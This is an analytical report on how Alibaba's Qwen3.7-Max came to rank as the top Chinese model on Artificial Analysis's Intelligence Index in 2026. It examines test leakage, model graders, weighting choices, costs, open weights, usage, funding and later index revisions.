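These two tests allow a partial check on whether leaked questions produced Qwen3.7-Max's lead over Kimi K2.6. If they did, the lead should be smaller on the private tests than on the public ones. But the private tests supplied about one point of the 2.7-point lead, more than their share of the weight. They also supplied about 3.7 points of Qwen3.7-Max's 5.1-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

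This check is less reliable because most of the advantage on private tests came from declining to answer, which a lab can train a model to do without seeing the questions. CritPt avoids this problem because it gives no credit for declining. Qwen3.7-Max's lead there over the best of its main Chinese rivals may have been only about five attempts out of 350, which could be a single problem solved in all five tries. The CritPt results therefore don't suggest that Alibaba's score was inflated, but the gap is too small to establish a lead.

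Terminal-Bench Hard contributed more than a point to Qwen3.7-Max's lead over Kimi K2.6, and its tasks were public, so they could have been in the model's training data. Alibaba says it trained the model on many combinations of tasks, tool-running software and automatic checkers, to keep it from learning tricks that work in only one set-up. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes this approach, which should help the model's skills carry over to new settings. But Alibaba's account doesn't address whether the training data included test questions.

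Leaked test questions change the order of the models only if some labs benefit more than others. All the labs had access to the same public questions, so leaks could raise every score without changing the order. The best evidence of an uneven effect is CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on unpublished tasks, but CAISI had not tested Qwen3.7-Max.

Outsiders can't check the questions in private tests for mistakes, so they have to trust Artificial Analysis. The questions also aren't completely secret, because testing a closed-weight model means sending them to the lab's servers. The lab could in principle keep them, although it wouldn't have the official answers.

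### Language models as graders

Language models graded four of the ten tests in version 4.0, which together made up about 48% of the weight. The graders came from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was also ranked in the index.

The May results show little sign that models used as graders favored their own answers or those of related models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded GDPval-AA and was far behind GPT-5.5 on it. On AA-LCR, which an Alibaba model graded, Qwen3.7-Max scored slightly below Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.7. A small bias is still possible, since nobody knows what scores a neutral grader would have given.

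The risk is higher on GDPval-AA, where the grader judges the quality of reports and slides and may favour a particular style or layout. On the other three tests, it only checks whether an answer matches the official one, which leaves limited room for subjective judgement.

Even on that test, only a very large bias would have cost Alibaba first place in China. It takes 120 Elo points to move the index by one point, so Kimi K2.6 would have needed a rating about 320 points higher to catch up with Qwen3.7-Max on the index. That is more than GPT-5.5's lead over Qwen3.7-Max on the test. But a shift of only about 85 Elo points would close the gap between Qwen3.7-Max and Opus 4.7.

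Artificial Analysis has since replaced all four graders. From version 4.1, a panel of three models judged GDPval-AA, and by September the panel consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With a panel, one model's bias is less likely to decide the result, but all three judges came from American companies that compete with the Chinese labs.

In August, Artificial Analysis began using one newer OpenAI model to grade the other three tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly after the update and the ranking stayed largely the same. This is fairly good evidence that poor grading on those three tests did not determine the order. It is weaker evidence about GDPval-AA, which the update didn't change.

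### English and text

Artificial Analysis described version 4.0 as a text-only test suite in English, according to VentureBeat. A company in Shanghai that needs a model to draft contracts in Chinese would learn little from it, and the models could rank differently on that work.

Artificial Analysis runs a separate Multilingual Index for this reason. It covers 16 languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each. It can show whether a model answers knowledge questions as accurately in another language, but multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of how well it writes.

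The index's restriction to text probably helped Qwen3.7-Max, because models that accept images, such as Kimi K2.6, got almost no credit for that ability. A buyer who needs a model to read scanned forms or charts can't use Qwen3.7-Max. Artificial Analysis has since added questions with images and now grades text-only models on them too.

Leaving out images and other languages makes the scores easier to interpret, because averaging English, Chinese, text and images into one score would hide even more differences. But the result becomes misleading when someone shortens it to "the best Chinese model" without saying what the model was best at.

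### Would other weights give another order?

Artificial Analysis has to decide how much each category counts toward the index, because no calculation can show that coding, for example, should count for 25%. It has changed the weights several times. The general category counted for 25% in January, 18% in June, 30% in September and 25% again in October.

Anyone can try other weights using the published test results. The first row of this table has the published scores, and the other rows are approximate because some individual results are rounded or inferred. Some of GPT-5.5's individual results come from the high setting.

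| Weighting | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.7-Max | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| All ten tests equal | 61.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Without the general category | 61.7 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| AA-Omniscience by accuracy only | 62.9 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 53.8 |

GPT-5.5 stays first under all four. With equal weights, Qwen3.7-Max overtakes Opus 4.7, mainly because instruction-following counts for more and office work for less. Without the general category, Qwen3.7-Max falls 2.5 points behind Opus 4.7. So the order of those two models depends on the weights as well as on chance.

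Alibaba's lead in China is more reliable, but it doesn't hold under every scoring method. If AA-Omniscience counted only correct answers and gave no credit for declining to answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro would tie with Qwen3.7-Max. This comparison probably understates Qwen3.7-Max's performance, because the model would answer more questions if Alibaba had trained it for that kind of scoring.

Artificial Analysis could avoid choosing the Intelligence Index's weights by hand, as it does for its Progress Index. It would still have to choose the tests, and readers could no longer reconstruct a score with simple arithmetic. The fixed weights at least let anyone work out how different weights would change the results.

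Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use. It also says the index is more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric. That is a strong claim, and the company has a commercial interest in making it because it sells benchmarking services.

### Other rankings from the same weeks

On Arena's text ranking, where people vote for the better answer, the preview version of Qwen3.7-Max was 13th, compared with fifth for Qwen3.7-Max on the Intelligence Index. Part of the difference comes from counting several models from the same lab. The 12 models ahead of it on Arena included several versions each of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and Alibaba was sixth among the labs, according to SuanNi. On the Intelligence Index, Alibaba was fourth among the labs.

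The preview did better in categories that resemble the index's tests. It ranked seventh in mathematics, ninth in expert-level prompts, ninth in software and IT, and tenth in coding. The index doesn't directly test everyday conversation, so a model can excel at its hard problems and still lose votes for how it writes.

The Arena result also applies to the preview, a slightly different model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the preview joined the text ranking on 14 May. It lists the final model as joining only Code Arena, the web development ranking, on 25 May.

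Human voters have biases too. In March, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and on 12 May it began counting the votes from them. It found that people in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model by the same company. It estimated both effects and corrected the ratings for them. Unlike the Intelligence Index, Arena has no fixed list of questions that a lab could train on, so their agreement on which Chinese model ranks first is valuable even though they measure different things.

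Alibaba's best result was fourth place on Code Arena. GPT-5.5, which led the Intelligence Index, was only eleventh there, according to Build Fast with AI. The blog argues that preference voting understates GPT-5.5's ability, but voters may equally have liked the websites built by other models better. Either way, OpenAI's lead over Alibaba depended on the kind of work.

Qwen3.7-Max was the top Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, the Vals Index, Epoch's index and both Arena rankings. This agreement is stronger evidence than a single ranking, although the lead on the Vals Index was small. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro's interval of 146.9 to 156.9 overlaps most of Qwen3.7-Max's.

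The rankings are much less consistent about which Chinese lab came second. Moonshot was ahead of DeepSeek on the Intelligence Index, but behind DeepSeek on the Vals Index and behind Z.ai in Code Arena.

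## What did the ranking leave out about competition between the labs?

Artificial Analysis computes the Intelligence Index from test results alone, so a model's score doesn't depend on its price, how many people use it, or whether they can download it. The labs competed on all of these in spring 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was not the leading Chinese model on several of them.

### What the tests cost to run

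The models differed widely in how much text they wrote to answer the index's questions. These are the output tokens, including reasoning, for version 4.0:

| Model | Output tokens | Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.5 million | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.3 million | 57.2 |
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | **96.7 million** | **56.6** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 112 million | 57.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 166 million | 53.9 |
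| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 187 million | 51.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote about four times as much as GPT-5.5 and scored almost nine points lower. All six models wrote more than the index average of 35 million tokens, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. But Qwen3.7-Max was fast, at 208 tokens per second, which tied it for third place in Artificial Analysis's speed measurements.

The models ranked very differently on cost. Artificial Analysis reported that running the index in April cost $4,811 for Opus 4.7, $1,071 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $948 for Kimi K2.6 and $544 for GLM-5.1. In late May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, which cut V4 Pro's cost to $268. GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times as much, or roughly $3,200, according to Chow's *DeepSeek V4 Pro tops global bang-for-buck ranking after 75% price cut* in the South China Morning Post.

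At Alibaba's list price of $7.50 per million output tokens, Qwen3.7-Max's output alone comes to about $725, nearly three times the cost of DeepSeek's whole run after the discount.

### Why the price per token misleads

Labs advertise prices per million tokens, but the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies widely. When the cost of each run is divided by its output tokens, GPT-5.5 is about 50 times as expensive per token as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was only 12 times as expensive for the whole set of tests because it produced far fewer tokens.

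Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, is another example. Its token prices are lower than Qwen3.7-Max's, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. But it generates so many tokens that each task costs more than twice as much, $1.13 compared with $0.54, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Input prices also matter, especially for agents, which typically resend the whole history of a job to the model at each step. The provider can keep the part it has already processed, called cached input, and charge less for it. Alibaba charges $0.25 per million cached tokens for Qwen3.7-Max, a tenth of its normal input price. DeepSeek charges as little as $0.0036, about 70 times less than Alibaba, while its output price is only about nine times lower. DeepSeek's price advantage on a long job with many steps is therefore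 much larger than the difference in output prices.

### What an extra point cost

In June, Artificial Analysis introduced a measure that avoids most of these problems. Cost per task is the total cost of running the index on a model divided by the number of tasks. The company also began to account for cached input. The scores in this table are from version 4.1 of the index, which came out at the same time:

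| Model | Index v4.1 | Cost per task | Cost of 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 | $400 |
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | **47** | **$0.54** | **$5,400** |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | $9,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 | $17,800 |

The Qwen3.7-Max figures are from August, and the others are from June. Opus 4.8's cost per task had risen to $2.03 by August, so Qwen3.7-Max might have looked slightly cheaper in June.

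A buyer who moved from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Qwen3.7-Max paid 50 cents more per task for three more points, or about 17 cents per point. Moving from Qwen3.7-Max to GPT-5.5 added eight points for another 45 cents per task, or less than 6 cents per point. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 added one point and cost another 79 cents per task.

A company could have got roughly the same average score as with Qwen3.7-Max by sending a random 27% of its tasks to GPT-5.5 and the rest to DeepSeek V4 Pro. This would have cost about 30 cents per task instead of 54. The calculation uses rounded scores, but the mix would still be cheaper if the gap between the two Chinese models were a point larger or smaller.

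Whether the extra points are worth the money depends on how much a failure costs. If the index were a success rate, which it only loosely resembles, GPT-5.5 would succeed on 11 more tasks out of 100 than DeepSeek V4 Pro and cost $95 more. The extra spending would be justified if each failure cost more than about $8.60, the price of a few minutes of a lawyer's time. A company that uses a model to sort millions of product reviews can tolerate many more errors.

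### What Alibaba kept closed

Customers could choose among hosts for Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 because those models had open weights. Artificial Analysis lists only one provider for Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba.

Open-weight models did particularly well when price counted. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis identified 13 models that no other model beat on both score and price. Nine of them had open weights, including Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro.

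Alibaba began keeping its best models closed earlier than the debate in spring 2026 might suggest, and has sold every model in the Max line only as a service since the line began in January 2025. In 2026 it closed more of its range. On 2 April it released Qwen3.6-Plus, its third closed model in three days (Ding, 2026, *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, Bloomberg). It also started charging for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool.

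Alibaba still gave away capable models. Qwen3.6-27B scored 45.8 on version 4.0 of the index, about 11 points below Qwen3.7-Max but almost six above Alibaba's closed flagship from January. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes if each is stored in 4 bits, so it can run on a good home computer. The flagships of the three rivals Alibaba named were all much larger.

### The departure of Lin Junyang

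Lin Junyang, the technical lead of the Qwen team and a prominent advocate of open models, resigned on 3 March. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant), left at the same time. The head of Qwen Code had left for Meta in January. Zhou Hao, who had worked on Gemini 3.0 at Google DeepMind, took over post-training, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), which translates reports by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr.

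LatePost linked the resignation to a reorganisation. Alibaba planned to split the Qwen team into separate groups for stages such as pre-training and post-training, which would have reduced Lin's responsibilities. Lin had argued that these groups should work more closely together. Alibaba's managers told staff at an emergency meeting that they were expanding the team and that internal politics had nothing to do with it.

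Alibaba's Max line was already closed while Lin ran the team, so his departure doesn't necessarily explain the company's new closed models. Commercial pressure could explain both those models and the reorganisation. LatePost reported that people inside Alibaba had questioned whether free models were hurting sales of paid access.

One investor predicted at the time that losing this group would set Qwen back by at least six months to a year, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* in KrASIA. Qwen3.7-Max came out 11 weeks later and ranked first among Chinese models. But Lin's team may have done much of the groundwork, so the score is weak evidence of how well Alibaba could replace him.

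### The case for closing and the case against

When a lab publishes the weights of its best model, other companies can sell it too, and they can charge less because they didn't pay to train it. Keeping the weights closed gives Alibaba more control and lets it charge more of the model's users directly. Ding notes that the company wanted AI revenue partly to offset weakness in its e-commerce business. ByteDance, an aggressive competitor in cloud computing, also kept its models closed.

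The argument for open weights is also partly commercial. Early releases brought Alibaba quick feedback from developers, which it used to improve later versions. Cheng reports that some companies and universities that started with a free Qwen model later bought services from Alibaba Cloud. The revenue from this is hard to measure.

Customers have reason to prefer open weights, because they can adapt the model to their work and choose a host that keeps none of their data. VentureBeat's *Did Alibaba just kneecap its powerful Qwen AI team* reported that more than 90,000 businesses used Qwen through Alibaba Cloud or the office app DingTalk, and that many had moved to it for its mix of strong performance and open weights. If Alibaba's best model is closed, those businesses have less reason to choose it over an American one.

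They can also go to another Chinese lab. LatePost named Cursor, an American maker of coding software, among the companies that built products on Qwen. According to the Fortune article *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. The delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work.

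Moonshot's results seem to weaken the case for keeping model weights private. Its revenue doubled in about a month during the spring even though it published its weights. But that revenue started from a small base, and nobody knows what Moonshot would have earned with closed models. Alibaba changed course in August and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

### Who used the models

Much of the public evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which cites CNBC, Chinese models had more than 30% of its traffic every week from 8 February and as much as 46% in some weeks, up from an average of 11% in 2025. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to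 DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions.

A model's rank on the index had little to do with how much people used it. In one week of March, the four most used models on OpenRouter came from Xiaomi, StepFun, MiniMax and DeepSeek (Lv, 2026, *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*). In mid-June the top three were DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. GPT-5.5 was 13th. The article names nine of the ten most used models, and none is from Alibaba, although Qwen3.7-Max had been out for four weeks. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most used, had scored almost ten points lower than Qwen3.7-Max on version 4.0 of the index.

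These figures overstate the Chinese labs' share of the work because OpenRouter counts tokens, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models use a lot of them. If Chinese models used twice as many tokens per job as the others, a 46% share of tokens would be only 30% of the jobs. Tokens are also a poor guide to revenue. As Chinese open models grew to more than half of OpenRouter's use, its revenue per token fell by about 60%, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026).

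OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either, since they chose a service built for switching between models. Alibaba also sells Qwen3.7-Max through its own cloud, and OpenRouter's rankings don't include those sales. Venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz noted in June that open models still handled only a fraction of all AI use. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' AI purchases in August, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), which used spending data from the finance company Ramp.

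Alibaba compares well on downloads. People had downloaded its open Qwen models more than a billion times by March, according to Caixin Global's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026). But one company can download a model many times, or download it once and never run it. The total also covers more than 400 models released since 2023 and doesn't include Qwen3.7-Max, which can't be downloaded.

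ByteDance led in consumer apps but barely appeared on the index. Its Doubao app was approaching 200 million daily users in March, according to Cheng.

### Revenue and investors

Alibaba earned far more from AI than the start-ups did, though its figures cover more than language models. Alibaba (2026) reported 8.97 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) in revenue from AI-related products for January to March, or $5.2 billion at an annual rate. In a separate statement, Alibaba (2026) forecast that revenue from AI models and applications would reach an annual rate of 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the following quarter. This suggests that most of the AI revenue came from other products, such as computing power.

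Moonshot's annualized recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, after it released Kimi K2.5, and $200 million in April, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). The April figure equals about $17 million a month. More than half of its revenue had come from outside China since February, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

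Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was 724 million yuan, about $105 million. Almost three-quarters of it came from installing models on customers' own servers, though the company also gave models of this kind away. Its API revenue was growing much faster, and by March 2026 it had reached an annual rate of $250 million, 60 times as much as a year earlier, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), a set of notes on the company's earnings call. Z.ai also raised its API prices by 83% that winter, so Chinese labs weren't simply undercutting one another.

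This growth did not make the start-ups profitable. Mo and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, more than six times its revenue, and MiniMax lost $1.87 billion. Alibaba could spend more than either because it held 521 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, even though its free cash flow for the March quarter was minus 17.3 billion yuan, partly because of advertising and other spending to win users for the Qwen app.

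Investors didn't follow the index closely. This table compares the labs' scores in May with their value in mid-June, from South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*:

| Lab | Best model in May | Index v4.0 | Value in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 53.9 | $30 billion |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 51.5 | $59 billion |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 51 | $95 billion |
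| MiniMax | M2.7 | 49.6 | $17.7 billion |

Moonshot had the best score but was worth less than a third as much as Z.ai. This may be partly because anyone could trade shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, which had been listed in Hong Kong since January, while Moonshot and DeepSeek negotiated with a few large backers. But the valuations of the two listed companies also diverged. In early May both were worth more than $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round*. By mid-June MiniMax had lost a large part of that value, even though its new M3 model scored five points higher than M2.7.

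DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). A later regulatory filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly put the company's value at more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Founder Liang Wenfeng supplied about 20 billion yuan himself. Most of the other investors got no voting rights and can't sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Liang had told them that research came before short-term profit, which may help explain how DeepSeek could cut its prices by 75%.

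Alibaba and Moonshot weren't entirely separate competitors. Alibaba's model displaced Moonshot's from first place in May, but Gordon notes that Alibaba is also one of Moonshot's investors.

### Computing power

American export controls kept the most advanced AI chips from Chinese labs. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. The index doesn't account for how many chips a lab needed to reach its score, so it can't show which lab used its computing power best.

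The shortage affected even Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business. At the emergency meeting in March, Qwen researchers asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while their own team did not have enough. Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's technology chief, acknowledged the limits and blamed historical factors. Qwen employees had told 36Kr that the lack of capacity slowed their work. The core Qwen team had slightly more than 100 people, while ByteDance's model division reportedly had almost 2,000.

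Alibaba had an alternative that the start-ups lacked, because its T-Head unit designs chips. By May, Alibaba was running more than 100,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips in its public cloud. But more than 60% of T-Head's computing capacity served outside customers, which fits the researchers' complaint. Alibaba makes money now by renting out that capacity, but it might get a better model later by giving it to the Qwen team.

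Demand at Z.ai had exceeded the available computing power since February, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). In response, the company adapted its models to Chinese chips, and it says they now run about as efficiently on those chips as on the best foreign ones. DeepSeek planned to spend its new funding mainly on computing infrastructure, hiring and model development, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026).

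Releasing open weights can ease a small lab's chip shortage, because other companies can then serve its models on their own chips. Alibaba gains less from this because it rents out chips itself.

A lab can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Gordon reports that Anthropic has accused its competitors Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax of doing this illicitly. The accusation doesn't establish how much distillation contributed to any of their scores. If it contributed a lot, the Chinese labs' progress depended partly on the American models they were trying to catch up with.

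## What happened to the score and the Chinese lead after May 2026?

Qwen3.7-Max stayed first among Chinese models for about four weeks. Z.ai overtook it in mid-June with GLM-5.2, and Alibaba had not regained the lead by late November. Qwen3.7-Max's score fell from 56.6 to 46 in June and to 29 by late October. Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests, but the model hadn't changed.

In late November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one, compared with 3.6 points on the day Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max. The gap widened mainly when Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

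### The June revision

Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.0 of the index with version 4.1 on 16 June. Agentic tests now made up half of the total, up from about 42%. The company dropped IFBench, the test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the best models. It also updated three agentic tests, replacing Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1, the phone company test with τ³-Bench Banking, and the first version of the office-work test with GDPval-AA v2.

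IFBench and the phone company test had supplied almost 13 of Qwen3.7-Max's 56.6 points. The banking test was far harder. In August, the best score any model had achieved on it was 51.3%, while Qwen3.7-Max had got 94.7% on the phone company test. Scores therefore fell for every model, though not equally:

| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
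| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | **56.6** | **46** | **−10.6** |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.9 | 43 | −10.9 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

The scores for version 4.1 are rounded, so each change could be off by up to half a point. Qwen3.7-Max's score of 46 comes from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*.

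GPT-5.5's lead over Qwen3.7-Max grew from 3.6 points to about nine. Google's model fell as far as Alibaba's, so the revision didn't favour American labs in general. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most ground, narrowing its gap with Qwen3.7-Max from 5.1 points to about two.

### Why GPT-5.5 pulled away

GDPval-AA v2 had the highest weight in the new version, 20%. Artificial Analysis set human performance at a rating of 1000, switched to a rotating panel of models as judges, and raised the limit from 100 turns per task to 250. Qwen3.7-Max gained little from the higher limit because it took only about 14 steps per task.

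The Decoder reported that Qwen3.7-Max's successor gained 468 Elo points to reach 1739, which puts Qwen3.7-Max at 1271, against 1531 for GPT-5.5 in June. At those ratings, the judges should prefer GPT-5.5's work to Qwen3.7-Max's in about 82% of direct comparisons, and Qwen3.7-Max's work to the human work in about 83%. The judges are language models, however, and may not choose the work a client would.

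With the usual conversion, the difference in ratings is worth

20 × (1531 − 1271) / 2000 = 2.6 index points.

This is a large part of the nine-point gap, but it explains little of the growth since May, because GPT-5.5 was already 239 Elo points ahead on the old version of the test. This table splits its lead over Qwen3.7-Max by test, in index points:

| Test | Lead on v4.0 | Lead on v4.1 | Change |
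|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench | 1.5 | about 4.4 | +2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience | −2.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| GDPval-AA | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| IFBench | −0.6 | removed | +0.6 |
| The other five tests | 2.5 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| **Total** | **3.2** | **about 9** | **+5.8** |

The first column adds up to 3.2 instead of the published 3.6 because some of GPT-5.5's results are for a lower effort setting. The 4.4 is what remains of the nine points after everything else is subtracted. It implies that GPT-5.5 led by an average of about 15 percentage points on the new command-line and banking tests.

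AA-Omniscience had the next largest effect. Version 4.1 gave more weight to correct answers and less to avoiding false ones, which removed most of the advantage Qwen3.7-Max gained by declining to answer.

The same adjustment accounts for more than half of DeepSeek's recovery. On version 4.0, its tendency to guess put it 3.6 points behind Qwen3.7-Max on AA-Omniscience alone. The new weights reduced that gap to 1.8 points.

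Qwen3.7-Max would still have led the Chinese models on the new tests, but only narrowly. The order below it changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro on version 4.0, but on version 4.1 it tied with MiniMax M3 and was ahead of the other two.

### From 47 to 29

On 6 August, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1, which had new grader models and a corrected edition of the banking test. Qwen3.7-Max's score rose to 47. Artificial Analysis said most models moved by less than a point, but several leaders gained more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose from 57 in July to 60 in August, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 61 to 63.

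Two larger revisions followed in September. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, which had been worth about 5.5 points to Qwen3.7-Max on version 4.1. Two much harder tests came in:

- AA-Briefcase has the model work on business projects that span several weeks and come with thousands of files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The spring's models were poor at this. Kimi K2.6 had a rating of 815, which converts to only 16 points out of 100.
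- GDP.pdf asks questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. The best result in September was 33.2%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Version 4.3 replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office workflows in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model gets no credit for a workflow if it breaks any of the business rules. Artificial Analysis announced that the command-line test moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0.

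In late October, Artificial Analysis listed Qwen3.7-Max with a score of 29, probably on version 4.3 of the index rather than version 5.0, which came out on 27 October. The model's page lists the version 4.3 tests first, including GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, which version 5.0 dropped. The tests that version 5.0 added appear later, among the extras. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* also gives that model a score of 44, which matches its score on version 4.3.

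A score of 29 would also be implausibly high for version 5.0. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a far stronger model, scored 44 on version 4.3 but only 32 on version 5.0. Raschka (2026) recorded scores from version 4.3.2, a patch, on 24 October, so the 29 most likely comes from that version.

| Version | In use from | Qwen3.7-Max | MiMo V2.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 56.6 | 53.8 | about 65 |
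| 4.1 | 16 June | 46 | 42 | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | 47 | – | 62 |
| 4.3 | September | 29 | 26 | 50 |

Qwen3.7-Max's lead over Xiaomi's model stayed between about three and four points, while its gap behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from about eight points to 21. Scores for models of similar strength changed by similar amounts, but the harder tests widened the gap between the strongest models and the rest. Qwen3.7-Max's score of 29 was still one point above the median for models in the same price range.

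The cost of running the index on Qwen3.7-Max also rose, from $0.54 per task in August to $0.93 in late October, although the model's token prices were the same.

Artificial Analysis doesn't score every older model on each new version of its index. At the start of November, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's collection that had a page on the Artificial Analysis site had a total score for version 5.0.

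### Three new leaders in two months

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1, five points more than Qwen3.7-Max on the same tests, so Alibaba lost the Chinese lead to a better-scoring model. MEO Advisors still ranked Qwen3.7-Max first among Chinese models on 7 June, about two points ahead of MiniMax M3. Artificial Analysis did not yet include GLM-5.2 among the leading open-weight models it named on 16 June, but later dated the model's arrival to the middle of that month. Qwen3.7-Max therefore held first place for about 28 days, almost exactly as long as Kimi K2.6 had.

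GLM-5.2 also led the Chinese models for about a month. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 57 and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was the last of four major launches in eight days (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Until June, only models from Anthropic and OpenAI had scored above 50 on version 4.1 of the index. By mid-July, models from Z.ai, Moonshot, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) had done so too.

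Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, up from one trillion in its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Its rating on GDPval-AA v2 rose from 1190 to 1668, which added almost five index points. It also answered 46% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, up from 33%, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that K3 needed 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 to run the index. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, nearly four times the price for K2.6.

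Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August, and it scored 56, one point below Kimi K3. Twelve days later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 at 60 on version 4.1.1 of the index, where Qwen3.8-Max had 58. Within three months of its release, Qwen3.7-Max was 13 points behind the best Chinese models. It was also behind Qwen3.8-27B, a small Alibaba model that can run on a good home computer and that scored 52 in August, as Willison noted with some astonishment.

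### How Qwen3.8-Max gained ten points

The largest known part of the ten-point gain came from GDPval-AA v2, which tests office work. An increase of 468 Elo points on that test added about 4.7 points to the index.

The new model took 64 steps on each task instead of 14. Unlike its text-only predecessor, it could also look at its own work, and Alibaba trained it to inspect the slides and pages it made as images, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The training tasks varied in length, number of files, and available tools. One reward system graded the results by running code, comparing text and images with written criteria, and having agents check the work.

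The published results don't separate the effect of better vision from that of more steps. Spending four times as long on a report would normally improve it, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps alone.

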